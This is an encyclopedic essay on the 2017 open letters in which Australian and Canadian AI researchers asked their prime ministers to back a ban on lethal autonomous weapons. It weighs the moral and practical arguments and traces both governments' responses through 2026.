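# The 2017 open letters asking Australia and Canada to back a ban on autonomous weapons

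## What the two letters asked for and why

In November 2017, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers in Australia and Canada sent nearly identical open letters to their prime ministers, Malcolm Turnbull and Justin Trudeau. The researchers asked each government to use a United Nations meeting later that month to support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and then to work with other countries on a new treaty. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, organised the Australian letter. Ian Kerr, who held a research chair in ethics, law and technology at the University of Ottawa, led the Canadian one.

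### The weapons and the treaty

States have never agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. A common starting point is to define it as a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further human intervention". This definition comes from *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013), which Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, gave to the UN Human Rights Council.

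A human pilot on the ground decides when a Predator drone fires. Writing in The Conversation on the day the letters came out, Walsh asked readers to picture the same aircraft over Iraq with a computer in the pilot's place, making the final decision to launch a Hellfire missile. The airframe would not have to change. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Shapiro, 2019), a briefing for Canadian parliamentarians, compared autonomous weapons to self-driving cars, which look like other cars and differ mainly in their software. Some weapons already in service come close to being autonomous, such as Israel's Harpy, which circles over a chosen area after launch and attacks enemy radars with no human involved.

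The meeting was part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states negotiated in 1979 and 1980. The United Nations (2018) describes the convention as a framework treaty to which members attach a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they decide to ban or restrict. The five protocols so far cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. In March 2018 the convention had 125 member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The members act by consensus, so any one of them, including any major military power, can block a new protocol or even further discussion of a subject.

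After three years of informal talks, the members agreed in December 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them, to discuss autonomous weapons formally. Its first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because a few states had not paid their dues. It was rescheduled for 13 to 17 November, and the letters were timed to coincide with it. The group could make recommendations that might feed into a treaty, as Walsh explained, but it could not negotiate one. Governments could still take a public position in Geneva that week.

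### Two earlier letters

Walsh had helped organise two earlier open letters on the subject. Thousands of researchers signed the first, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which appeared at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. The institute, a think tank, hosted the text online and helped manage the list of names. The signatories feared an arms race above all. They argued that autonomous weapons need no rare raw materials, so they would become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and would reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

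The second came from industry in August 2017. According to the press release, the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), 116 founders of AI and robotics companies in 26 countries signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. (Walsh's page, UNSW's *Open Letter to UN*, has a later count of 137 founders in 28 countries.) The press release announced a call for a ban, but the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), does not contain the word "ban". Its signatories implored governments only to "find a way to protect us all". Fortune (2017) noted the difference and called the letter more circumspect than the press release.

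The November letters were blunter than either, using the word "ban" and dropping the word "offensive". In *Why we should ban killer robots*, Walsh (2015) had been "perfectly happy to concede" that the Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, was a good thing, since a supersonic missile leaves no time to consult a human. He exempted it because it was defensive. The November letters contain no such exemption, so only the phrase "meaningful human control" separates the weapons to ban from the weapons to keep.

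### The two texts side by side

Both letters are dated 2 November. The University of Ottawa (2017) announced the Canadian letter on 6 November, and UNSW released the Australian one at the same time, when it was already 7 November in Sydney.

The Australian letter, *An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2017), has 122 signatories, all from universities and research bodies, including about a dozen deans and heads of school. One signatory was the philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose 2007 article on killer robots Heyns had cited. The Canadian letter, *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017), had five authors: Kerr, a legal scholar, and four of the best-known people in machine learning, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Rich Sutton and Doina Precup. More than 200 Canadian researchers had signed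 it at release; The Independent's *‘Killer robots’ that can decide whether people live or die* put the figure at 216. The University of Ottawa then opened the letter to the public, and its page eventually listed more than 650 signatories, a less selective count than the Australian 122.

Each letter contains the same two requests in the same words. The first was to announce at the November meeting that the country supported the call to ban lethal autonomous weapons, making it the 20th to do so. The second was to commit to working with other states to "conclude a new international agreement" banning them. The researchers did not specify a CCW protocol, so the second request would also cover a treaty made outside the CCW.

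Walsh named the nineteen countries that had already called for a ban, so the next to do so would have been the 20th. Most of the nineteen are Latin American; the rest include Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Pakistan, Zimbabwe, the Holy See and the State of Palestine. The United Nations later listed the CCW members with established or emerging AI capabilities: Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of them was among the nineteen, so Canada would have been the first of them to call for a ban. By March 2018, Brazil, Iraq and Uganda had brought the total to 22.

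Whole paragraphs of the two letters match almost word for word, including the account of recent progress in AI, the requests, the welcome for the GGE and the closing appeal. The letters differ mainly in their references to each country. The Australians praised Turnbull's funding of research bodies. The Canadians thanked Trudeau for his government's "remarkable investment" and copied in four ministers and the chief science adviser. They cited the Ottawa Treaty as a precedent, the ban on landmines that Lloyd Axworthy initiated in 1996 as foreign minister, and added that Trudeau's father had first brought Axworthy into the cabinet. The Australians cited nuclear non-proliferation and their country's recent election to the Human Rights Council, then mentioned Heyns, who had raised the matter there in 2013.

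They quoted Heyns as saying that machines lack "morality and mortality", and that "many people believe" they should not have life-and-death powers over humans. In the corresponding passage of his United Nations report, Heyns makes the second claim in his own voice, without "many people believe". He was more cautious than the letter on policy, though, and had asked states for a moratorium rather than a ban (Article 36, *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, 2013).

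Much of the shared text can be traced to earlier writing. The passage on the scale and speed of war comes from the company founders' letter of August, with one significant change, from "Once developed" to "If developed". The moral claim closely resembles one Kerr had been making in writing since 2015.

### The moral line

The researchers made that claim in one sentence, writing that weapons that take the judging of targets and the use of lethal force out of meaningful human control are "on the wrong side of a clear moral line". By that standard, people must decide both whether a target is legitimate and whether to kill. The researchers gave no argument in either letter for putting the line there.

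Kerr (2015) explained in a newspaper article, *A Ban On Killer Robots Is The Ethical Choice*, why he had signed that year's letter. He wrote that debate so far had focused on how soon the weapons would arrive, whether they could obey the laws of war, and whether a ban could work if some countries ignored it. The robotics writer Evan Ackerman had just argued that no letter, declaration or ratified treaty would stop people from building armed robots. Kerr replied, "We know that. But that is not the point." He argued that letting a machine decide whom to kill was wrong whoever did it, and that efficacy alone could not justify playing "Russian roulette with the lives of others". He cited Charles Gonthier, a Canadian Supreme Court judge, who had written in another context that the difficulty of enforcing a ban is no reason to "throw up our hands". Kerr reused the same sentences in the media kit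 for the 2017 letter.

The move from efficacy to morality is not straightforward, because Kerr used "efficacy" to mean both whether a ban would work and whether the weapons would work, in the sense of fighting better or killing fewer of the wrong people. His reply to Ackerman addresses the first meaning by pointing out that murder laws do not stop all murders, yet nobody concludes that murder should be legal. That does little to answer someone who says the weapons would save lives.

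Heyns had already answered that objection in his United Nations report. Even if such weapons could comply with the laws of war and would save lives on average, he wrote, one would still have to ask whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, enemy soldiers included. If it is wrong, no level of technical competence can excuse it. He argued that a human being has to make the decision to kill and bear the weight of each death, and that handing the decision to a machine removes the moment at which a person might have deliberated and held back. The AI researcher Stuart Russell encountered a related argument in 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed him to ask for his support for its new campaign. Russell (2022) recalls that the email described human compassion as a check on the killing of civilians, and one that robots would lack. Human Rights Watch (2018) also gave the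 moral case a legal basis in the Martens Clause, which appears in the Geneva Conventions and in the preamble to the CCW. It reads the clause as obliging states to weigh moral considerations when no specific law covers a new weapon.

Walsh worried instead that armies would give machines decisions that the machines of 2017 could not make correctly. "I'm most worried not about smart AI but stupid AI", he wrote in The Conversation. This argument weakens as the technology improves, as Walsh accepted. He expected autonomous weapons to become more capable, and said his concern would then shift to their effect on the balance of power.

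The United States made the most detailed case against a ban in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, a working paper for the GGE's April 2018 session. It argued that automated targeting lets weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to bystanders. In Vietnam, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Greater accuracy means fewer bombs and smaller warheads. Software can also warn commanders that civilians are nearby, and self-destruct mechanisms can make stray munitions harmless. The paper concludes that states should encourage such innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" it.

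Heyns had already granted much of this. He noted that robots do not act out of revenge or panic and do not rape. A robot could also move closer to a stranger whom a frightened soldier might shoot at once, and fire only if fired upon. If machines obeyed the laws of war better than people did, there might even be a duty to use them. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, Walsh called the claim that robots could be more ethical than soldiers the "most interesting and challenging argument" for the weapons. He answered that nobody yet knew how to build such a robot, and that once somebody did, others would hack it.

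Walsh gave a better answer in April 2023 in *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*, a submission to a British parliamentary inquiry. He pointed out that most of the gain in precision is available without giving up human control. A person could choose the target and fire, and the weapon's only autonomy would be to break off the attack if it found that the target was not legitimate. This fits the American examples rather well. A laser-guided bomb goes where a person points the laser, and the paper's "lock-on-after-launch" missiles look for the target that "the human operator intends to hit". The researchers were not asking anyone to give up those weapons. A few of the examples are harder to dismiss, such as the CBU-105, a bomb that scatters smaller munitions which detect and attack armoured vehicles themselves. But the paper mostly shows that precision saves lives, which few people in this debate deny,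 and not that removing human control saves more.

Heyns also replied that leaders who risk none of their own soldiers might go to war more readily, so total deaths could rise even as deaths per conflict fell. This is plausible, but he offered it only as a possibility and had no figures for it. In 2015, Walsh cited leaked documents suggesting that nearly nine in ten people killed by drone strikes had not been the intended target, and predicted that the numbers would be "much worse" without a human in the loop. But humans made the decisions in those strikes, so the figure is at least as useful to his opponents.

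Some critics deny that there is a line to cross. The philosopher Jai Galliott, whom Walsh answered in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, held that no robot can really kill without human intervention, because people build it and send it out. Heyns noted that a commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if he "knew or should have known" of it beforehand, but a commander who cannot follow a weapon's programming may not have had that knowledge. Heyns thought states might close this gap by assigning responsibility in advance and recording every lethal use. If they did, Galliott's argument would be stronger, and the case for the line would rest on the need for human deliberation before killing.

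### Scale and speed

The second premise is that autonomous weapons would allow war on a larger scale than ever before "and at timescales faster than humans can comprehend", with the result that "machines—not people—will determine who lives and dies". Speed leads to this result because people cannot control a battle they cannot follow, even if they are formally in command.

Walsh explained elsewhere in 2017 that the need for soldiers limits what one person can order an army to do, but with autonomous weapons a single programmer could control a whole army. This is why he called them weapons of mass destruction. To illustrate the danger of speed, he pointed in 2023 to the stock market, where trading programs sometimes set one another off and prices crash within minutes. Exchanges have circuit breakers and can cancel the trades, but nobody can undo the first minutes of a war that two automated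 forces have started along a border.

The United States argued that speed can also be useful, pointing to automatic guns that intercept incoming rockets and mortar rounds and so give commanders more time to consider a response. That is a fair point about defence, which Walsh had conceded in 2015, and the missing word "offensive" would have helped to address it.

If killing by machine is simply wrong, Canada has reason to renounce it even if no other country does. But an arms race stops only if the other countries in it stop too, so the arms-race premise depends on whether a ban would work, a question Kerr had set aside in 2015.

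### Defining and verifying a ban

There are two standard reasons to doubt that it would. The first is that there is no agreed definition of what to ban. In Shapiro's comparison of national definitions, American policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would seem to include the Harpy. The British defence ministry reserved the term for machines that understand "higher-level intent", and added that none existed or was likely to soon. France reached much the same conclusion by similar reasoning. A government that used the British definition could therefore endorse a ban without giving anything up.

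Walsh regarded the dispute as a distraction. He told the British inquiry that UN treaties on nuclear weapons never define a nuclear weapon, which he saw as an advantage because the treaties also cover designs that do not exist yet. He expected an informal understanding to emerge that would permit Britain's Brimstone missile, which can pick out vehicles within a small area, but not weapons that operate on their own for minutes, hours or days. The analogy is imperfect because autonomy, unlike whether a warhead is nuclear, is a matter of degree. Still, diplomats could write a rule on how long and over what area a weapon may operate unsupervised.

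Verification is the harder problem. Heyns warned that robots are difficult to regulate, because the same platform can defuse bombs or carry a gun, and the underlying technology is largely civilian. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who had some sympathy for a ban, told Gizmodo that any AI research could be turned to war, "from autonomous cars to smarter chat-bots". Operators can also switch some weapons between more and less autonomous modes, so an inspector who examined a drone would learn little about how autonomously it operated later.

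Walsh replied in 2015 that weapon bans work more through stigma than inspection. Blinding lasers are technically easy to make, yet after the CCW protocol against them no arms company would sell one. Landmines still exist, but states have destroyed 40 million of them since the Ottawa Treaty, and he thought even a partly effective ban was worth having. These precedents are real, but they ban objects that a buyer can see in a catalogue and a journalist can photograph. A company could sell a remotely piloted drone with a clear conscience and leave the customer to make it autonomous by changing the software.

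Others thought a new treaty was unnecessary. McKendrick (2018), a British Army major on a fellowship at Chatham House, argued in *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* that states should first apply existing law and use the GGE to share good practice. Walsh gave chemical weapons as a counter-example. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already covered them, but states still found it worthwhile to conclude a stronger convention in 1993.

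### The appeal to leadership

The letters' last argument was addressed to the prime ministers personally. Both governments were spending heavily on AI and wanted credit for it. The researchers wrote that a country's reputation as a leader in the field would be secure "only if" it also attended to the legal, ethical and social side, and they offered their expertise to help with this. They also had a stake in how AI was used. Bengio had signed the founders' letter in August partly because of the harm autonomous weapons could do to AI's good applications.

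This is a thin argument for a ban, since a government can consider ethics and still conclude that existing law is enough. The precedents carried more weight, though neither fitted perfectly. The letter to Australia cited the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which limits who may have a weapon and lets several states keep theirs. The letter to Canada cited the landmine treaty, a much closer precedent because it banned a whole class of weapon and a middle-sized country had pushed it through. But that treaty was negotiated outside the CCW and so was not subject to its consensus rule, whereas the researchers were asking Trudeau to begin within the CCW.

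## How the Australian government answered

The GGE met six days after UNSW released the Australian letter, and Australia did not become the 20th country to call for a ban. The Australian Government's *Australian Statement* (2017) expressed many of the same fears as the researchers. It repeated the idea of a "third revolution in warfare" after gunpowder and nuclear weapons, which appears in both of the earlier open letters. It also raised concerns that the weapons would be cheap, that they had no "traceable precursor materials" and that armed groups would get hold of them. The 2015 open letter had argued from similar fears that governments should act before the weapons spread, but Australia concluded that a "sweeping prohibition" was premature and asked for more discussion of how states review new weapons.

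At the CCW's annual meeting a week later, Australia's diplomats called a "pre-emptive prohibition" premature. The Australian Government's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 22-24 November 2017* (2017) added a new argument, the "logical impossibility" of an uncontrolled or unpredictable weapon having any military use or passing a review.

Foreign Minister Julie Bishop replied to Walsh and his co-signatories on 1 March 2018, four months after the date on their letter. She told them it would be "premature to support a pre-emptive ban", according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's submission to parliament, *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2022–23* (2024). Walsh writes in *Open Letter to PM of Australia* that she also promised to stay active in the CCW and to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. In *Australia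 Out of the Loop*, a report for the Australian arm of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Caldwell (2020) quotes her assurance that "there will always be human interaction with autonomous systems".

Caldwell objected, correctly, that Bishop's promise does not guarantee human control over lethal force. An autonomous weapon is commonly defined as one that selects its targets "once activated", and whoever activates it has interacted with it. The promise therefore excludes none of the weapons that the researchers wanted to ban.

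General Angus Campbell, the chief of the defence force, told a Senate hearing in October 2019 that there was "no one answer" to where the human is in an autonomous weapon system, and that there never would be. The Australian Human Rights Commission noted that in 2020 Australia appeared to resist controls that would require a person to make the "trigger-pull" decision. The commission accepted that people also exercise control earlier, when they design and test a weapon. But the researchers had asked for human judgement about the target and the use of force, which nobody can exercise at the design stage.

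### A faster answer from KAIST

Walsh's next campaign, a threatened boycott of KAIST, took days. KAIST, one of South Korea's top universities, had opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems in February 2018. *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University* (Meyer, 2018) cites Korean media reports that the centre would create software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. Walsh said in Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* that he had been asking KAIST about the centre since early March.

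Walsh organised a boycott of KAIST, which 56 researchers from 30 countries announced on 4 April. In their letter, they vowed to end "all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until its president gave them assurances (Crowder, 2018). They would not visit the university, host its visitors or join its research until it promised not to develop AI weapons without "meaningful human control", according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban*.

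KAIST replied within hours. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, denied any intention to develop "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots", in a statement that the Future of Life Institute (2018) published. He also ruled out research on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Walsh at first said the reply left some questions unanswered, and consulted the other signatories. The signatories ended the boycott on 9 April, as TechCentral.ie's *Killer robot boycott ends* (2018) reported.

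The researchers had leverage over KAIST that they lacked over the Australian government, because a university depends on the goodwill of other academics. KAIST also gave up little. Shin said it had never meant to build such weapons, the centre stayed open, and the signatories had to take his word for what happened inside it. Still, he used the researchers' own standard, "meaningful human control", whereas Bishop had referred to "human interaction".

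### What "premature" meant

Australia explained its position more fully in November 2018, in *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Australian Government, 2018). Its diplomats said that states had no agreed definition of the weapons, had no broad understanding of the technology, and disagreed about whether such weapons existed or were even viable. The diplomats also wanted the GGE to look more closely at the benefits, including fewer civilian casualties. They considered a ban "premature at this stage".

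The word suggests that a ban might be right later. But a pre-emptive ban is meant to come before the weapon, so a government that waits until the weapon is familiar has rejected pre-emption altogether. States have not always waited, and participants at a March 2021 roundtable at the Australian National University cited pre-emptive bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, according to The Strategist, a Canberra think tank's commentary site. The diplomats also offered no test for when the time would be right. The closest thing to a test was an agreed definition, which any opponent of a ban could block indefinitely under the CCW's consensus rule.

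The lack of an agreed definition was a real difficulty, because the British and American definitions differ so much. The Human Rights Commission replied that Australia could at least adopt its own, as China had done, and that the industry department was already working on a definition of AI, which changes just as quickly. A national definition would help domestic policy more than a treaty. Australia weakened its own objection more than the Commission had when it co-sponsored a proposal in Geneva in 2023 that included a working definition.

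Whether the weapons exist also depends on the definition. The commission cited a UN panel's report on drones in Libya that could attack retreating soldiers without being connected to an operator. But Human Rights Watch, although it campaigns for a treaty, wrote in 2024 that human operators still supervised target selection for the drones and loitering munitions that armies were using in Libya, Ukraine and elsewhere. If so, a ban in 2024 could still have come before the weapons existed, more than six years after Australia first called a ban premature.

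The argument that uncontrolled weapons are useless also supports a ban, because if they are useless, Australia would lose nothing by renouncing them. A government could still worry that a treaty would prohibit useful weapons too, and The Strategist reported that Australia asserted an interest in fielding defensive autonomous systems. That worry is a reason to bargain hard over the text, but it does not justify avoiding negotiations. The uselessness argument also does not address the researchers' moral claim, because a predictable weapon under a commander's control can still kill people whom no human has judged to be legitimate targets.

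By 2021 the government was calling regulation by treaty premature, as well as the ban it had objected to in 2017. In August the defence department answered questions from Josh Wilson, an opposition Labor MP. It wrote that there was too little consensus and understanding for any attempt "to ban or to otherwise agree on a new legal framework", in a reply quoted in *Australia’s Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy* (McNabb, 2021).

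The officials added that autonomous weapons could save lives by reducing casualties and collateral damage. McNabb replied for the campaign that conflicts would escalate more easily if armies used such weapons without limits. Caldwell had shared Heyns's worry that wars would start more easily. Both arguments concern the number and size of wars, so they leave open whether an autonomous weapon would spare civilians in a particular battle.

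The official position also contained a tension, because it is hard to be confident that existing rules are sufficient if the technology is too poorly understood for anyone to write new ones.

### Reviews instead of a ban

Australia's confidence in the old rules rested mainly on Article 36, which requires each party to the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". According to the Human Rights Commission, the chief of the defence force has ordered a review of every new or modified weapon before it enters operational use. In each review, specialist lawyers in the defence department decide whether the item is a weapon, set out its normal use and technical details, and check it against the law of war. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* reports that the department told a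 parliamentary inquiry it would not deploy a weapon that could not be used lawfully.

Legal review is a useful safeguard. A drone that cannot tell soldiers from civilians should fail it, even without an international agreement in Geneva. But the lawyers can only apply existing law. Unless that law already requires a person to judge each target, a machine that reliably finds and kills enemy soldiers would pass, and the researchers wanted to prohibit such machines.

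The commission thought existing law might be stricter than that. Before an attack, a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The commission argued that no machine, however advanced, could do this because it cannot understand the value of a human life. If that is correct, every fully autonomous weapon should fail its review. Caldwell reached a similar conclusion and asked why Australia would not then rule the weapons out in advance.

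Reviews have practical limits too. The commission pointed out that states need not publish the results and that nobody can enforce the duty. It also cited evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry that few states can carry out reviews, and that a weapon that keeps learning in service may soon differ from the one the lawyers examined. The United States has never ratified the protocol, though it reviews weapons under its own policy. Given the researchers' fear of an arms race, the more serious shortcoming is that a review restrains only the country that conducts it, whereas a treaty would bind several rivals to the same rule.

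The parliamentary subcommittee heard both sides in 2024 and concluded that existing law was adequate. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, had told it that the law of war can in principle deal with new technology, although many rules may need reinterpreting. He also said that when a weapon causes a violation that no individual intended, the state that chose to use it is responsible, and the subcommittee agreed. State responsibility partly closes the gap in accountability, but it does not answer Heyns's objection that a person should deliberate before each killing.

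Australia has also tried to improve the legal reviews. It convened expert meetings in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025 on how to review autonomous weapons, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

### The proposals of 2022 and 2023

In 2022 Australia and five allies (Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) proposed an alternative to a treaty. *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* listed steps such as legal reviews, realistic testing, operator training and investigation of incidents. States would declare that they "intend to" implement these steps "as appropriate" in their own systems.

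In March 2023, the same six governments put forward *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), whose subtitle includes the phrase "prohibitions and other regulatory measures". Its working definition closely follows the American one, but applies only to weapons that use "lethal force". Article 36 (2023), a campaign group named after the review provision, objected to the word "lethal" because death is a possible outcome of using any weapon, not a characteristic of certain weapons.

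Under the draft, states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, cause civilian harm that would always be excessive, or carry out attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. Developers should consider limits on the types of target and on the area and length of an operation. Commanders "may need to consider" using an autonomous weapon where it would reduce the danger to civilians. Under the last article, the draft creates no new legal obligation.

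The six governments' prohibitions thus covered nothing that was still legal, since deliberate attacks on civilians are already unlawful with any weapon. The limits on time and area resemble the line that Walsh expected states to draw between Britain's Brimstone missile and weapons that roam for hours, but here they are only precautions for developers to consider.

*I, Killer Robot*, published in The Strategist, interprets the six-state position as an endorsement of lethal autonomous weapons, provided that states do not design them for use against civilians or "without meaningful human intervention". The second condition is stricter than the draft articles, which require effects that people can anticipate and control, and a responsible chain of command, but do not require a person to approve each target.

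### Under Labor

Labor won office in May 2022, between that year's two GGE sessions. Wilson and other Labor MPs had been critical in opposition. Maria Vamvakinou had called in parliament for legally binding rules, and Andrew Leigh had described the government's approach as "somewhat opaque". But the new government submitted the 2023 draft articles and told the GGE that year that it "remains to be convinced new international law is required". Matilda Byrne, who coordinates the Australian campaign, quoted that line in *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. She found Australia more constructive than before, though it still would not commit to meaningful human control.

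In November 2023 Australia voted for a General Assembly resolution on the "urgent need" to address autonomous weapons. The Australian Human Rights Commission took this as a sign that Australia's position was shifting, but in its own summary, *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry*, it wrote that Australia had not departed from its 2018 position. The vote committed Australia to very little. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the research organisation RAND Australia told the parliamentary inquiry that it "simply calls for more discussion and review". That same year Australia told the General Assembly that "the time is not yet ripe" to negotiate a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch.

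In 2024 Australia was among the states that tried to narrow the next General Assembly resolution, according to SafeGround's campaign briefing *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025). In April 2025 it still insisted that new law was unnecessary and that the CCW was the only place to discuss the subject. At the March 2026 session of the CCW's GGE, only five countries spoke more often than Australia, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The change of government had altered Australia's tone and its willingness to vote for further talks, but not its opposition to a treaty.

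Australia was meanwhile building autonomous systems. In 2017 it gave A$50 million over seven years to a research centre that brings together the defence department, arms companies and universities. The centre and UNSW's Canberra campus later took part in a A$9 million project on programming ethics and law into autonomous weapons. The air force and Boeing are developing an uncrewed aircraft, the Ghost Bat, and the arms company Anduril is building an uncrewed submarine, the Ghost Shark.

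The Human Rights Commission could not tell from official announcements whether either system would select and attack targets by itself. It found a hint of the army's thinking in a 2022 robotics strategy, which warns that the "slowest element in decision-making is becoming the human decision-maker".

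## How the Canadian government answered

When the letter reached Trudeau in November 2017, Canada's policy on autonomous weapons was a single sentence in that year's defence policy. It promised to maintain "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force, without explaining what was appropriate. On 22 October, eleven days before the date on the letter, Canadian diplomats had told the UN General Assembly that Canada would take part in the GGE and that the subject needed "a deeper understanding", according to Global Affairs Canada (2017), the foreign ministry.

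Mines Action Canada, which had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, sent its programme coordinator, Erin Hunt, to the November meeting in Geneva. Some governments there worried that a ban would hold back AI research in general. Hunt said the Canadian and Australian letters showed this worry was misplaced, since the people doing the research were asking for a ban. But Canada did not become the 20th country to call for one.

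Kennedy Stewart, a New Democrat MP, asked in a written question when Trudeau would respond to the letter, whether the government was working on a policy "beyond a single sentence", and what the government was doing to keep Canadian AI out of autonomous weapons at home and abroad. The government answered on 1 June 2018 by tabling a return, meaning it filed a document instead of printing its reply in the House of Commons' official record. Stewart's wording implies that the researchers were still waiting for a response that spring. Bishop had already replied to the Australians by then.

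The government stated its view of a ban more clearly in a paper it filed in the House on 30 May 2018, two days before the return. The paper, which Shapiro quotes, called a ban "premature, given that the technology does not currently exist". That reason would rule out any pre-emptive ban. Bishop had also used the word "premature" in March.

According to *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* (2020), Canada also argued that weapons able to make decisions on their own were already illegal, so no new rule against them was needed. The paper is by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute that supports a ban.

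### The instruction of December 2019

In mid-November 2019, Canada's diplomats were still arguing at the CCW's annual meeting that the legal debate should centre on compliance with the existing laws of war. They also supported two more years of GGE talks. Their statement does not mention a ban on autonomous weapons (Government of Canada, 2019).

Four weeks later, Trudeau reversed the position. On 13 December he published his mandate letters, which set out what each minister is expected to accomplish. He instructed his new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to "advance international efforts to ban the development and use" of fully autonomous weapons. Mines Action Canada called this "pretty big news" after years of "waffling", and thought a ban was possible in two to three years with enough political will. Project Ploughshares also welcomed the change in *Canada to support a ban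 on autonomous weapons*, but expected the defence department to resist it.

Shapiro pointed out that the instruction set Canada apart from France, the United Kingdom and the United States. She also noted that the government had issued no formal statement in support of a ban. Canada was not among the 29 governments that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had counted in favour that October.

### How much the letter contributed

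Kerr died in August 2019 and did not see the instruction. The instruction came close to his letter's second request, that Canada work with other countries towards a treaty. Stewart had cited the letter in Parliament, and more than a year after its release an article in OpenCanada cited it, along with new polling, to press the government to act.

The timing gives less support to the idea that the letter influenced the government. Nearly seven months after the letter, the government called a ban premature, and two years after it, Canada's diplomats in Geneva still said nothing about one. Meanwhile, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had urged states to prohibit the weapons in November 2018, ten more governments had joined the original nineteen, and Mines Action Canada had kept up its own campaign. Canada was also promoting an international partnership on responsible AI with France,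 and if it wanted a reputation in that field, it would have had a motive to oppose autonomous weapons even without the letter.

The wording of the instruction might be weak evidence that the campaigners influenced it more than the researchers did. The researchers had asked for a ban on "lethal autonomous weapons", whereas Trudeau wrote of "fully autonomous weapons systems", the campaigners' usual phrase. But others used that phrase too, including an MP in a written question to the House of Commons (2014) almost six years earlier.

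Neither Mines Action Canada nor Project Ploughshares credited the researchers with the change, although both would have welcomed the letter's success. Ploughshares mentioned the letter only to recommend its signatories as advisers. No minister or official seems to have publicly explained where the instruction came from. The letter probably helped campaigners keep the subject under discussion in Ottawa, but the evidence does not support a larger claim.

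### What became of the instruction

The foreign ministry started on the task quickly. On 12 February 2020, Champagne's office received a memorandum on how to advance the ban, Global Affairs Canada's *Delivering on mandate letter priority* (2020). Officials marked it "for information", so they were not asking him for a decision. Nine days later, Champagne set out his foreign policy priorities in a speech in Montreal and left autonomous weapons out.

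Canada then said nothing during a week of CCW talks in September, according to Project Ploughshares' *Canada’s efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*. The pandemic is a partial excuse at best, because Canada also contributed little when Germany brought governments and experts together online that April to discuss autonomous weapons, and again in November to discuss new technologies and arms control.

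Trudeau passed the instruction on to Champagne's successor, Marc Garneau, but apparently dropped it for the next minister, Mélanie Joly. Project Ploughshares' *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022) concluded that neither Champagne nor Garneau had implemented it. In March 2022, Canada joined Australia and four other allies in proposing voluntary good practices. A rival proposal from 23 countries, including Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, called for limits on certain weapons. The following month, Canadian diplomats seem to have missed most of an informal round of CCW talks.

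Canada did put its support for a ban in writing, so "never implemented" is a little harsh. *Commentary by Canada on the operationalization of the Guiding Principles* explains how Canada applied the eleven principles that the GGE agreed in 2019. It says that nobody could use a fully autonomous weapon lawfully, and that Canada was therefore committed to advancing efforts to ban such weapons. A few pages later, it says that the CCW needed further discussion "before calling for a particular outcome". A ban is a particular outcome, so it is hard to see how Canada could advance a ban while declining to call for any outcome.

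### What "fully" means

Canada could hold both positions partly because its officials had drawn an unusual distinction between fully autonomous weapons and lethal autonomous weapons. A fully autonomous weapon, lethal or not, would leave "no room for appropriate human involvement". A lethal autonomous weapon would be "less than fully autonomous", so a military might be able to use it lawfully. Under these definitions, Canada's promise to ban fully autonomous weapons did not cover the lethal autonomous weapons that the researchers had asked it to ban.

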